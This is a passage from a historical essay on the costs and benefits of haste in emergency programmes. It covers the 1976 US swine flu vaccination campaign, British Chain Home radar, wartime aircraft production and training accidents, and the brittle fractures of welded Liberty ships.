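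Ten days later three elderly people with heart disease died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended their campaigns, although investigators found no link. Vaccination recovered, reaching 6.4 million people in the second week of November. Later that month Denton Peterson, an immunisation officer in Minnesota, reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that spreads up the body and is sometimes fatal. A CDC doctor showed no interest in a single case, but Peterson searched the medical literature and found earlier reports of the syndrome after flu vaccination. More cases followed in Minnesota, Alabama and New Jersey. The CDC then surveyed neurologists in eleven states, and the preliminary results pointed to a higher risk of the syndrome among vaccinated people. On 16 December the government suspended the programme. That autumn investigators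 had found only one new human case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

In early 1977 the CDC's figures suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times more likely. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* (2014) gives the preliminary estimate as about sevenfold. A vaccinated person's risk of developing the syndrome was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million. If the elevenfold figure is right, the excess risk of developing it was about 1 in 115,000. Among 40 million vaccinated people, these risks imply about 350 extra cases and 20 deaths.

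Longer testing would probably not have revealed the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. A trial with 3,000 participants, the size of one that tested an early version of the vaccine, had about a 3% chance of including even one case. The hasty decision was to give a new vaccine to tens of millions of people before there was evidence that they needed it. Michael Hattwick, who ran the CDC's surveillance, had expected some neurological complications, possibly including Guillain-Barré, but did not know how many. The CDC had built an excellent system for finding side effects but had not decided what to do when it found one.

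The halt also put elderly and chronically ill people at risk, because the only available vaccine against A/Victoria, the ordinary strain, was mixed with swine flu vaccine. They could not get it until February, when Califano released the mixed doses after an outbreak in a Miami nursing home.

### What was wrong with the decision

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticise Sencer for combining several decisions into one. Manufacturers had to buy eggs within about two weeks, but nobody could inject a dose before the summer, so Ford could have ordered the vaccine in March and decided later whether to use it. Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, recalled the thinking in the White House: "So why decide twice? Commit now and be done with it." Neustadt and Fineberg do not argue that the government should have done nothing. They reject the suspicion that Ford acted for electoral reasons, and they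 allow that the programme might count as a qualified success because it vaccinated twice as many people as any previous flu campaign.

The combined decision also had no provision for changing course. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed. Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. By then most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week. If officials had told Ford 10% in March, they would have had to give him a lower figure in July, but they had called the probability "unknown", so he had no earlier figure to compare. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give numbers, which they considered unscientific.

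Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the experts should have estimated probabilities or, failing that, answered Alexander's question about what evidence would change the plan. They suggest an automatic trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. In 1977 Congress's auditors similarly recommended fixed points for reviewing any programme that rests on very limited data. Sencer objected that officials had reviewed the programme three times. They had, but nobody had written down the plan's assumptions in March, so the reviewers had little to check it against.

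These criticisms come from people who knew that no epidemic had arrived, and Neustadt and Fineberg admit they had the advantage of hindsight. But critics raised the central objection before the outcome was known. In April 1976 Alexander wrote to Sencer urging him not to vaccinate unless there was another outbreak, though he accepted that the government should make the vaccine. Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey epidemiologist who had sent the first samples to the CDC, criticised the plan on national television that month. He weakened his case by predicting disabling reactions in about 15% of the population, which was far too high.

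### Insurance against a danger that did not arrive

Sencer and Millar defend the programme as insurance. They write that when lives are at stake, "it is better to err on the side of overreaction ...", and add that the programme's direct cost, $137 million, was tiny compared with that of a pandemic. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist who had argued most strongly that a pandemic was coming, still maintains in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that the science available in 1976 supported immediate vaccination rather than stockpiling. Sencer and Millar are less certain, and concede that the decision to begin vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak "is worthy of serious question and debate".

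Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some committee members may have had separate odds in mind for the virus spreading and for it being as deadly as in 1918. At the low end, a 2% chance of it spreading and, if it spread, a 2% chance of it being that deadly would give a 0.04% chance of both. If such a pandemic killed one million Americans, Mathews's figure, the expected toll would be 400 deaths. Vaccinating 200 million people at a fatal risk of 1 in 2 million would kill about 100. By this rough calculation, which counts only deaths and assumes a perfect vaccine, the insurance argument for vaccinating everyone rather than doing nothing holds even at these odds. Including deaths from a milder pandemic would strengthen it.

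The case for vaccinating at once is weaker when the alternative is stockpiling, because a government with vaccine in storage can still use it if the virus returns. Waiting would fail to save only those who die before the campaign catches up. If, to take an invented figure, they made up a quarter of the total, waiting would lead to about 100 expected deaths from influenza and avoid about 100 from the vaccine, so the two plans would tie. If the chance of spread were 20% instead of 2%, vaccinating at once would be clearly better.

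But the chance fell after March. If eight months without an outbreak had cut it from 2% to 0.2%, the expected toll from a repeat of 1918 would have been 40 deaths, and vaccinating everyone would have been worse than doing nothing unless the benefit in milder pandemics made up the difference. Nobody could have done this exact calculation at the time, because the vaccine's fatal risk was unknown, but officials could have seen that the expected benefit was shrinking while the risk was not. The insurance argument is therefore a much stronger justification for making the vaccine in March than for injecting it in October.

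It also leaves out how a false alarm affects the response to the next warning. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals* describes lasting effects on people's willingness to be vaccinated and a loss of public confidence. Neustadt and Fineberg, writing much closer to the events, thought the effect on the general public was small, but that the CDC had lost the trust of journalists and politicians, who would be quicker to accuse it of raising false alarms. Both effects are hard to measure, but an agency that expects to issue more warnings has reason to take them into account.

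Because the expected epidemic never came, the 1976 programme is a useful comparison case for judging hurried vaccines. When a campaign saves lives, its success can hide faults in how officials chose it. This one saved none, so its faults are easier to see. Outcome bias, the habit of rating a decision by how it turned out, can also make a decision look worse than it was, so it helps to imagine that the epidemic had come. If a deadly wave had begun in August, as the worst wave of the 1918 pandemic did, the vaccine would not have been ready. If it had begun in mid-December, about 40 million people would already have been vaccinated, nearly all of them adults. The public would probably have remembered Sencer for foreseeing the danger, but the programme would still have been late and most children would have had no protection.

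Making a vaccine early does not require a commitment to use it. In both 1976 and 2020, manufacturers began production before the trials had finished, but in 2020 the government did not commit to using the doses until the FDA had seen the results.

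## British radar and Allied aircraft production in the Second World War

Britain's air-raid warning radar was also insurance against an uncertain danger, since war with Germany was only a fear when work began in 1935. If war had not come, Britain would have wasted only some money and the time of a few dozen scientists, because a radar station, unlike a vaccine, poses no medical risk to the people it protects. The aircraft that Britain and the United States later built in a hurry did put people in danger, including thousands who never saw combat.

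### Chain Home and the third-best rule

Late in 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard to look for better defences against bombers. Britain's only early warning at the time came from a huge concrete mirror on the Kent coast that collected the sound of engines. Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, told the ministry that a radio "death ray" was impossible but that radio might detect aircraft. The ministry wanted a demonstration before it would pay for research, and on 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt's team picked up a BBC transmitter's signal bouncing off a bomber (Glueckstein, 2022). The Treasury then allowed £12,300 for the first year. By the end of July the team could detect aircraft 39 miles away.

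Each station of Chain Home, the network that followed, sent out short pulses of radio waves from fixed aerials on steel towers 110 metres high. The pulses spread across a wide arc of sky, and an aircraft there reflected a tiny part of each one to a second set of aerials. Radio waves travel 300,000 km a second, so the 320 km round trip to an aircraft 160 km (100 miles) away took just over a thousandth of a second. A screen showed the operator this delay, which gave the range. She found the direction by comparing the echo's strength in two aerials set at right angles, and the height by comparing its strength in aerials at different levels on the tower.

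The range was accurate to within one or two miles, but the bearing was poor. An error of 12 degrees, about the worst to expect, would misplace an aircraft 100 miles away by some 20 miles. According to the Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), staff in a central "filter room" ignored the bearings where they could, took the ranges from two stations, and placed the aircraft where the two arcs crossed.

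Watson-Watt later described his approach as giving the forces the third best to go on with, because "the second best comes too late, the best never comes". In practice this meant avoiding anything that still needed inventing. According to Scanlan, in *Chain Home Radar*, engineers were already using many of the key parts routinely before 1930, and time was so short that "the less the development needed, the better". Choosing familiar parts made the project both faster and less likely to fail. Many hurried programmes instead save time by overlapping the steps of an ambitious design, which adds risk.

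Britain had five radar stations ready for the Munich crisis of September 1938 and 21 when war broke out a year later. British physicists built the first cavity magnetron, the device that made compact and precise radar possible, only in early 1940, and the RAF could not direct fighters by radar over land until late that year. If Britain had waited for either advance, it would still have been relying on concrete sound mirrors to detect aircraft in the summer of 1940.

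### What the haste gave up

Britain mostly sacrificed performance. Chain Home faced out to sea, so once raiders crossed the coast the RAF depended on volunteers with binoculars. Chain Home also missed low-flying aircraft until the RAF added Chain Home Low stations at the end of 1939. Its height readings were unreliable, and mass raids in 1940 sometimes produced more reports than the system could handle.

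Errors in a warning system can kill people. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* notes that wrong heights and numbers occasionally sent British pilots into dangerous situations. On 6 September 1939, three days into the war, a false alarm sent fighters up over the Thames estuary, where Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes and killed one of the pilots. Accounts commonly blame a radar station that mistook friendly aircraft inland for raiders at sea. But pilots were safer with a flawed radar chain than they would have been with no radar, which is the fair comparison.

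Some of the harm came from work the scientists did not do. A reviewer in Physics World asks why they failed to foresee that inland radar would matter as much by night as Chain Home did by day. Effective night defence arrived early in 1941, too late for the raids of the previous autumn. Kirby and Capey (1997), in *The air defence of Great Britain, 1920–1940*, examine why the RAF's scientists concentrated on intercepting enemy bombers and neglected Britain's own. That neglect contributed to inaccurate bombing. In 1941 an official study of photographs found that only one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

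### How far radar decided the Battle of Britain

The best argument for radar's importance is the warning time it gave. A German bomber flying at 200 mph could cross the narrowest part of the Channel in about six minutes, while a British fighter needed about ten minutes to climb to 20,000 feet. A lookout on the cliffs would therefore have given the alarm too late. Chain Home radar could detect a high-flying formation 100 miles away, half an hour before it arrived and often while it was still assembling over France.

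Without radar warning, the RAF would have needed standing patrols. If each fighter could patrol for an hour, keeping twelve over each of five sectors through fifteen hours of daylight would have taken 12 × 5 × 15 = 900 flights a day, with only 60 aircraft in the air at a time. On 15 August 1940, one of the heaviest days of the battle, Fighter Command made 974 flights. Patrols would have used nearly all of that effort, and most would have met no enemy aircraft.

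Opinions differ on how much radar contributed to the result. Invention & Technology's *Radar Saves The Day* says that victory "hinged on" radar. Adolf Galland, who commanded German fighters, wrote after the war that radar and the control network gave the British an advantage his side never overcame. By contrast, Major Gregory Clark's *Deflating British Radar Myths of World War II* (1997) lists radar's pivotal role in the battle among its myths, and Clark called Chain Home's long-wave technology a dead end. Churchill wrote that the battle was fought "by eye and ear". Radar Pages' *The Chain Home radar system* responds to Clark that critics are judging the equipment by later standards, and that it succeeded because it combined available parts with a good reporting system.

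Much of this disagreement disappears if "radar" means the whole system of stations, filter rooms, telephone lines and controllers. Clark accepts that the RAF had integrated Chain Home well with its command and control. The Air Ministry history credits victory in the battle to the interception technique that officers and scientists worked out in trials at Biggin Hill from 1936. They did this before the chain existed, assuming the warnings would come, which also saved time without endangering anyone.

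The outcome also depended on a German mistake. On 15 August Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, doubted whether further attacks on the radar sites were worthwhile, because he believed that none of those already attacked was out of action, but the bombing three days earlier had silenced the station at Ventnor, on the Isle of Wight. If he had kept attacking the sites, the decision to build a fixed chain of tall towers in known places might look worse than it does now. Some historians also argue that the Royal Navy would have stopped an invasion whatever happened in the air, and *Did Radar Win the Battle of Britain?* (Cumming, 2007) is part of that debate. If these historians are right, radar saved fewer people from occupation than the popular account claims, though it still helped to protect people from bombing.

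### The H2S trials and the magnetron

When the RAF learned how badly its crews were bombing, it hurried to improve their accuracy. H2S, a radar carried in the bomber, used the different echoes from water, open country and buildings to draw a rough picture of the ground at night or through cloud. Churchill gave it the highest priority. On 7 June 1942 the Halifax bomber V9977, carrying a trial set, caught fire in the air and crashed near the Welsh border, killing all eleven people aboard. The dead included Alan Blumlein of the electronics firm EMI, one of the country's most gifted engineers.

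An investigation in the 1980s traced the fire to one of the 48 lock nuts that mechanics had loosened and retightened during a recent adjustment of the engine's valves. They had left it too loose. A valve broke in flight and let burning fuel out under the engine cover. The airflow kept the propeller turning, so the failed engine went on pumping fuel into the fire. The pilot had flown Halifaxes for only 13 hours. The extinguisher bottles may have been empty, and the investigators suspected that the visiting engineers had no parachutes, which would explain why nobody jumped from 15,000 feet.

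Haste helps to explain why an inexperienced crew was flying an early model with known design faults, carrying several people whom the project could hardly replace. It does not fully explain the crash, because a loose nut could bring down an aircraft in peacetime too. Leaving the extinguishers unchecked and taking off four parachutes short saved very little time, perhaps an hour.

Flying H2S radar over Germany risked revealing the cavity magnetron, a copper block that generated powerful radio waves about 10 cm long. The set worked best with a magnetron, but explosive charges did not reliably destroy the block, so the Germans would sooner or later find one in a wreck. They might copy it, and they would certainly learn which wavelength to listen for. Coastal Command had the most to lose, because it was about to use the same technology to hunt submarines. The klystron, a valve whose principle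 was already public, was a safer alternative, but it produced far less power.

Ministers chose the magnetron, and bombers first used H2S on the night of 30 January 1943. Three nights later the Germans shot down a Stirling bomber near Rotterdam and recovered its H2S set. They built a receiver, Naxos, that detected the new radar, but submarines did not carry it until the autumn. By then the Allies had won the decisive convoy battles of that spring with the help of the new radar. German night fighters also used Naxos to home in on bombers, and estimates differ on how many crews died as a result.

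The gamble was reasonable given what was known at the time, because its supporters expected to lose a set and were betting that the Germans would be slow to respond. It still came close to failing. If a usable detector had reached the submarines by April, people would probably cite the decision today as a blunder.

### Beaverbrook's summer

In May 1940 Churchill put Lord Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner, in charge of a new Ministry of Aircraft Production. He had the factories concentrate on five types of aircraft, seized materials meant for other uses, demanded seven-day weeks and had crews strip wrecks for parts. British factories then built fighters much faster than the government had planned in January.

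| 1940 | Fighters planned | Fighters built |
|---|---|---|
| April | 231 | 256 |
| May | 261 | 325 |
| June | 292 | 446 |
| July | 329 | 496 |
| August | 282 | 476 |

Air Chief Marshal Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, wrote that the effect of Beaverbrook's appointment "can only be described as magical". Sceptics reply that output had already passed the plan in April. The Spitfires of June also came from factories, tools and orders that the Air Ministry had arranged years earlier, and some of the increase came at the expense of spare parts and bombers. David Edgerton's *Britain's War Machine* (2011) describes Britain as a rich industrial power that was already building more aircraft than Germany, which makes the rescue story less necessary. Beaverbrook probably did bring some deliveries forward in the most important weeks, but the table can't separate his share from growth that was coming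 anyway.

Either way, his methods mostly risked money and future output. The RAF accepted more danger in pilot training. Once aircraft were plentiful, Dowding found that his main shortage was trained pilots, and that summer the RAF cut the final course for new fighter pilots to about two weeks. Some joined their squadrons with between ten and twenty hours on the type they would fight in. Extra aircraft did not help pilots who could barely fly them, and the short course put those pilots in greater danger from both the enemy and accidents.

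### Fifteen thousand deaths at home

The United States expanded its air force faster than any country had before. In the year to June 1943, the Army Air Forces flew three and a half times as many hours as in all the years from 1921 to 1940. The aviation historian Tillman (2011) counts 52,651 accidents inside the continental United States between December 1941 and August 1945, of which 6,039 were fatal. The accidents killed 14,903 people, about eleven a day, and destroyed 13,873 aircraft.

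*Fatal Army Air Forces Aviation Accidents in the United States, 1941-1945* (Mireles, 2024) counts more than 15,530 deaths and more than 7,100 aircraft. It covers a longer period but counts fewer aircraft, probably because it includes only fatal accidents. For comparison, the Army Air Forces lost about 4,500 aircraft in combat against Japan. RealClearHistory's *Sobering Stats* (2019) describes the nearly 15,000 dead as killed in training, which is too narrow because the totals include people who died delivering or transporting aircraft.

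Most of the deaths in these figures, which are often blamed on haste, would have occurred at any pace, because flying in the 1940s was dangerous and the Army did an enormous amount of it. The rise in the death rate is a better measure of the effect of haste. According to Office of War Information figures in TIME's wartime report *Army & Navy*, 13 in every 1,000 Army student pilots died in training before the war, and 20 in every 1,000 died during it. About 193,000 pilots graduated between 1939 and 1945. If all of them had faced the extra 7 in 1,000, the rise would account for some 1,350 deaths, less than a tenth of Tillman's total.

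This estimate is rough. It leaves out crews on later courses and ferry flights, where hurried training also did harm, and the office that released the figures wanted to reassure the public. It also assumes that the pre-war rate would have held for a much larger and more varied intake. But it suggests that trading safety for speed in pilot training caused perhaps a few thousand deaths, and that the rest of the 15,000 resulted from having a large air force at all.

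Cutting training further would have been worse. By 1944 Germany was sending fighter pilots into combat with about a third of the flying hours that new American pilots had, and they died in accidents and in battle faster than German schools could replace them.

### The B-29 and the Typhoon

The American B-29 heavy bomber nearly reversed Watson-Watt's rule. It had pressurised cabins, remotely controlled guns and a new engine, the Wright R-3350. The Army ordered it in quantity in 1941, more than a year before one flew, because it feared that Britain would fall and America would have to bomb Germany from across the Atlantic.

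The B-29's engines overheated, and their casings contained magnesium, which burns fiercely. On 30 December 1942 the second prototype had an engine fire on its first flight. On 18 February 1943 it caught fire again, and Boeing's chief test pilot, Eddie Allen, tried to bring it back to Seattle. It hit a meat-packing plant, killing all eleven people aboard and about twenty on the ground. Flight testing largely stopped for about four months, while the factories kept preparing to build the aircraft.

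By the end of 1943 the Army had taken delivery of almost 100 B-29s but could fly only about 15 of them. Engineers were still changing the design, so each bomber went from the factory to a modification centre for rebuilding. In March 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, found that none was ready to go overseas. Mechanics in Kansas worked around the clock and had about 150 ready by mid-April. The bombers flew their first combat mission in June. The engines kept failing, and by a widely repeated count, enemy fighters and guns brought down only 147 of the 414 B-29s lost in operations against Japan.

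The Army ordered a second heavy bomber, the B-32, in case the B-29 did not work. But both used the R-3350 engine, the part most likely to fail, so an engine problem could stop both. The XB-39, a B-29 with a different engine, did not fly until December 1944.

Despite the crash and the rebuilding, overlapping production with testing probably did save time. Engineers had still not fully fixed the engine in 1945, so an air force that waited for a sound one would most likely have missed the war. The value of the time saved is harder to judge. Britain did not fall, so the original emergency had passed before the bomber was ready. The bomber went instead to the Pacific, where its fire raids killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night. An assessment that counts only the deaths of American crews therefore omits most of the people killed. Historians still dispute how much the raids hastened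 Japan's surrender.

The RAF took a smaller gamble with the Hawker Typhoon, a British fighter that entered service in 1941 with an unreliable engine and exhaust fumes leaking into the cockpit. The RAF needed it to catch the new German Focke-Wulf 190, which outclassed the Spitfires of the time. In 1942 Typhoons began to lose their tails in flight. These failures killed about two dozen pilots, including Kenneth Seth-Smith, a Hawker test pilot, in August 1942. Hawker riveted metal plates around the joint between the tail and the fuselage, but the failures continued. Engineers later traced many of them to a bracket in the elevator controls that cracked from vibration.

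The RAF considered abandoning the Typhoon but kept flying it while engineers looked for the cause. Grounding it would also have led to casualties. According to a Royal Australian Air Force summary of an article on the Battle of Britain, an extra 25 mph can win battles, and a pilot in a slower aircraft is also in danger. In 1942 the Typhoon was one of the few British fighters that could catch low-level raiders on the south coast. Its later reputation for destroying tanks in Normandy is partly undeserved, since British researchers who inspected the battlefield found far fewer tanks hit by its rockets than its pilots had claimed.

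### What the numbers of aircraft bought

In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft, while Germany and Japan built about 68,000. Richard Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) counts air power among the main reasons for the Allied victory, partly because bombing forced Germany to pull fighters and guns back from the front. Phillips Payson O'Brien goes further in *How the War Was Won* (2015). He calculates that the great powers spent most of their war production on air and sea weapons and that the famous land battles destroyed only a small part of what they produced. In his account the Allies won by destroying equipment in factories and in transit, or by preventing Germany and Japan from making it.

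Historians who give the Eastern Front the most weight object that most German soldiers who died in battle died fighting the Red Army, and that factories alone could not capture territory. Both sides can be partly right, because Germany could not use tanks and fighters in Russia that it kept at home or never built.

Even on O'Brien's view, the case for haste weakened as the war went on. An extra fighter in July 1940 might have affected the result, but one more among 163,000 aircraft could hardly have done so. The Army Air Forces recognised a similar point in 1944, when they cut back pilot training because they had more trainees than they needed. The same accident rate was therefore harder to justify in 1944 than in 1942.

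Germany, which was losing the war, took a bigger risk. In September 1944 its air ministry asked for a cheap jet fighter made largely of wood and meant for half-trained glider pilots from the Hitler Youth. Heinkel's design, the He 162, first flew about three months later, on 6 December. Allied bombing had destroyed the plant that made the best wood glue, and the acidic substitute ate into the wood. On the first flight a glued undercarriage door tore off. Four days later, in front of officials, part of the wing came away and the aircraft crashed, killing the pilot, Gotthold Peter.

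Production of the He 162 went ahead, some of it in an underground factory where concentration camp prisoners worked as slave labour. The main unit to fly it lost 13 aircraft and about ten pilots in its few weeks of operations, mostly in accidents, and shot down at most one or two Allied aircraft.

Seth-Smith's Typhoon and Peter's He 162 were both hurried fighters that broke up in the air, killing their pilots. Histories usually treat the Typhoon's faults as teething troubles and the He 162 as a folly, partly because the Allies won. But the German decision was also worse given what was known at the time. By September 1944, Allied attacks on oil plants had left the German air force short of fuel for the aircraft and pilots it already had, so thousands more fighters would have been grounded. Galland also opposed the scheme, preferring to concentrate on the Messerschmitt 262, a jet already in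 service.

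## Liberty ships and their brittle fractures

Most of the aircraft, fuel and food that America sent to its allies went by sea, and in early 1942 German submarines were sinking cargo ships faster than the Allies could replace them. To make up for these losses, American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships between 1941 and 1945. These were plain freighters that each carried about 10,800 tons at 11 knots.

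The planners followed something like Watson-Watt's rule and avoided anything that needed inventing. They adapted a British tramp steamer whose basic design was at least 25 years old and chose an old type of steam engine because the navy needed the modern ones. The exception was the hull, which they decided to weld rather than rivet. Few people had experience building large welded ships, and some of the hulls cracked, a few right across.

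### Why welded ships were quicker to build

To rivet two plates together, a gang of several people overlaps them, lines up holes through both, and hammers a red-hot rivet into each hole. A single welder can join the plates by melting their edges together. Welding also saved the weight of the overlaps, and new yards could do without the compressors, air pipes and pneumatic tools that riveting needed. *Investigation of the National Defense Program* (1944), a report by Harry Truman's Senate committee monitoring war production, describes these advantages.

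The larger gain came from moving work away from the water. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) explains that a yard's output depends mainly on how many ways it has (the berths on which it assembles hulls) and how long each ship occupies one. A yard with 12 ways can launch 73 ships a year if each ship occupies a way for 60 days, and 146 if each occupies it for 30. To shorten that time, the yards welded large sections inland, where workers could lay plates at a convenient angle or use automatic welding machines. Cranes then lifted the sections onto the way for final joining.

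The first Liberty ship took 244 days from keel laying to delivery. The average fell to about 105 days by July 1942 and to just over 50 by June 1943.

### How a ship can break in calm water

Steel normally stretches before it tears, which absorbs energy and blunts the tip of a crack. Below a certain temperature, which depends on the steel, it snaps with almost no stretching. Steel becomes brittle more easily at a notch, meaning any sharp corner, gap or flaw that concentrates stress. Engineers call a steel notch-sensitive if a notch makes it brittle at its working temperatures. They can test for this by breaking a small notched bar with a swinging pendulum and measuring how much energy the bar absorbs.

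A ship's hull bends like a beam, so its deck is under tension when the ends carry more weight than the middle or when a wave lifts the middle. The deck of a Liberty ship had large cargo hatches, and the stress concentrated at their square corners.

Once a crack has started in brittle steel, it becomes easier to extend. In a wide plate under an even pull, a crack runs when

σ√(π*a*)

reaches a limit set by the steel, where σ is the stress and *a* is half the length of the crack. A crack four times as long therefore needs only half the stress. In a riveted hull, a running crack usually stopped at the edge of its plate because the next plate was a separate piece of steel. The Truman Committee compared such a hull to a patchwork quilt. Welding joined the plates into one continuous piece, so a crack could run from one to the next.

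The *Schenectady* shows how these conditions combined. She was a T2 tanker, a larger welded ship from the same emergency programme, though many accounts, including Thompson's, call her a Liberty ship. On the night of 16 January 1943, soon after her sea trials, she was at her builder's dock in Portland, Oregon. The harbour was calm, with the water at about 4°C and the air at about −3°C. The deck and both sides split just behind the bridge with a noise that could be heard a mile away. Only the bottom plating held. The middle of the ship rose out of the water while the bow and stern settled into the river mud.

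According to *Schenectady T2 tanker*, a case history from the welding research organisation TWI, the crack began at a defective weld in a part of the deck where the design concentrated stress. The average tension in the deck was only 68 newtons per square millimetre, less than a third of the tension that permanently stretches ordinary ship steel. Shipbuilders considered the steel acceptable for riveted ships. The yard repaired the *Schenectady*, and she went back into service.

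Ten ships, eight of them standard Liberty ships, had suffered dangerous fractures by then, but none had broken in view of a city. In April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy set up a Board of Investigation. Its members came from the Navy, the Coast Guard, the Maritime Commission, which ordered the ships, and the American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that certified them.

### How many ships failed

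The Board's 1946 final report covered 4,694 welded merchant ships of all types, of which 970 had fractures of some kind. *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* (Cushing, 2016) cites the Board's figures that the main deck or bottom fractured completely in 25 ships, eight of which were total losses, and that structural failures killed 26 people. About one ship in five had fractures, but only about one in 590 was a total loss.

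Much larger numbers circulate, mostly because writers mix ship types, degrees of damage and ways of counting. Investigators called a fracture "class I" if it destroyed the ship or made it unsafe, and "class II" if it could grow into class I. An engineering case study by UNC Charlotte, based on a 2003 article by the historian Christopher Tassava, reports that 127 ships had class I fractures. Other figures count damage reports, and one ship could have several. Kobayashi's *Brittle fracture of Liberty Ships* gives three such totals.

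| Number | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Ships of all types, total losses | Cushing |
| 25 | Ships of all types, complete fracture of deck or bottom | Cushing |
| 103 | Liberty ships with a class I fracture | Thompson |
| 127 | Ships of all types with a class I fracture | UNC Charlotte |
| 970 | Ships of all types with any fracture | TWI |
| 1,031 | Reports of damage to Liberty ships | Kobayashi |
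| 1,441 | Reports of damage to all types | Kobayashi |
| 4,720 | Separate items of damage | Kobayashi |

Kobayashi also writes that more than 200 Liberty ships sank or were damaged beyond repair. That number can't be right if the Board found eight losses among ships of all types. He probably took it from a figure of 233 ships "sunk or incurring serious damage", which he quotes from another author, and most of those ships must have been repairable.

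### Steel, design and workmanship

At first, investigators mainly suspected locked-in stress, which remains in a hull after its welds cool and shrink. The Board concluded in 1946 that this contributed little. The fractures came from the combination of notches and steel that was notch-sensitive at the temperatures in which the ships sailed.

UNC Charlotte also reports that the official investigators attributed 25% of 2,504 fractures up to August 1945 to faulty workmanship, 20% to a mixture of poor workmanship and poor design, and 55% to designs so bad that perfect workmanship would hardly have helped. These shares describe where the notches came from. The investigators assigned no share to the steel, presumably because it was a factor throughout.

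About half of the serious fractures in Liberty ships started at the hatch corners, which were badly designed. TWI reports that in the T2 tankers, half of the fractures started in welds that were not near a hatch corner or similar feature.

Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, began studying the fractures in 1943, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. She established that steel snaps instead of stretching below a critical temperature, and that the North Atlantic was cold enough to bring the ships' steel below it. The physicist Athene Donald explains in Occam's Typewriter's *Celebrating a Pioneering Engineer* (2023) that the cold steel let cracks start, and the large continuous sheets of a welded hull let them spread. Imperial College London's *Who was Constance Tipper?* presents Tipper's finding as showing that the steel, and not the welding, was to blame. This is too simple,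 because builders had used similar steel in riveted ships without the same trouble.

Tipper's work influenced later ships more than wartime ones. Cambridge University Engineering Department's *Constance Tipper* says engineers did not realise the full implications of her work until the 1950s, when the "Tipper test" became the standard way to measure this kind of brittleness.

### Changing the design during production

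The builders could not wait for a full explanation, so they dealt with the notches and the continuous path that cracks could follow. Under an order of August 1943, they rounded the hatch corners. They also moved the ladder opening, which had weakened the deck. To stop cracks running between the deck and the sides of the hull, they separated the two and joined them with riveted angle bars (gunwale bars). From February 1944 they added slots in the deck, covered by straps, for the same purpose. Yards also began welding from the middle of the ship towards the ends, which left less stress in the hull.

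The remedies seem to have worked. UNC Charlotte reports that no ship with gunwale bars ever failed in service. The Truman Committee found that by May 1944, the welded ships delivered up to June 1943 had suffered 32 incidents per 100 ships, while those delivered later had suffered only about 9. This comparison favors the later ships because they had spent less time at sea and been through fewer winters, and over 60% of the incidents had happened between December and March. But Thompson also found a large improvement in a study of one yard that accounted for length of service.

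### Thompson's study of the Los Angeles yard

Economists had long used the Liberty yards as their best example of learning by doing, in which workers become more productive through repetition alone. Each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had built, the labour needed per ship fell by 12 to 24%. That interpretation holds only if the last ship was as good as the first. Thompson doubted that it was, and went to the National Archives for records of Calship, one of the largest yards, in Los Angeles.

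He found the labour hours, building dates, fractures and war damage of each ship. The first ship took 1.73 million hours of work, and the quickest, delivered in June 1943, took 406,000. He measured quality by whether a ship had developed a class I or class II fracture by February 1946. Of the 306 standard Liberty ships in his data, 63 had developed one, including 19 with class I fractures.

Thompson then used a probit model to estimate how a ship's chance of fracture depended on the hours of direct labour spent on it, its length of war service, the date when the yard laid its keel, and whether that was before or after the design changes of spring 1943. Ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. For a ship with 2.5 years of service, cutting direct labour from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the predicted chance of a fracture from about zero to almost a third. The design changes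 lowered it to about a tenth at 350,000 hours. A second model, based on how long each ship lasted before it cracked, gave similar results.

There is other evidence that haste damaged the work. Some yards paid bonuses for speed, and a few welders responded by "slugging", or dropping unmelted rods or pieces of iron into the groove between two plates and covering them with a thin weld. At Calship some unskilled welders had skilled friends or relatives take the qualifying tests for them. The American Bureau of Shipping also officially favored speed, telling inspectors and yards in early 1942 that "early completion of serviceable ships is of greater national importance" than full durability.

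But cutting corners explains little of the rise in productivity, most of which came from completing the half-built yard and investing in cranes and prefabrication plant. Thompson converted the fractures into labour by assuming that each class I fracture took a ship out of service for two months and required 150,000 hours of repairs, and that each class II fracture took one month and 50,000 hours. The expected labour lost to fractures never exceeded 3% of the labour that the first ships had needed. His calculation does not account for the crews' lives. In the abstract of his 2001 article, Thompson writes that part of the measured increase came at the expense of quality.

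The study covers one yard and does not account for where the ships sailed, which matters because cold is one of the causes. Faster yards also did not always have more damaged ships. By early 1944, about 8% of the ships from Permanente No. 2, in Richmond, California, had suffered some structural damage, including minor damage, compared with 43% of Calship's. Yet Permanente built faster, finishing its last Liberty ship in 27 days, while Calship took 48. The Truman Committee warned that some yards had sent more of their ships into cold waters, so better work may not explain the whole gap. Still, Permanente's record suggests that a yard could build very quickly without a high rate of fractures.

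### What slower building would have cost

In 1942 the Allies and neutral countries lost about 7.8 million gross tons of merchant shipping. American yards delivered 746 merchant ships that year, totaling 8.1 million deadweight tons. Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume, while deadweight tonnage measures the weight it can carry. At the Liberty ship's ratio of roughly two gross tons to three deadweight tons, the American deliveries come to about 5.4 million gross tons. British and Canadian yards made up much, but not all, of the difference. In 1943 American deliveries rose to about 12.8 million gross tons by the same conversion, while losses fell to about 3.2 million.

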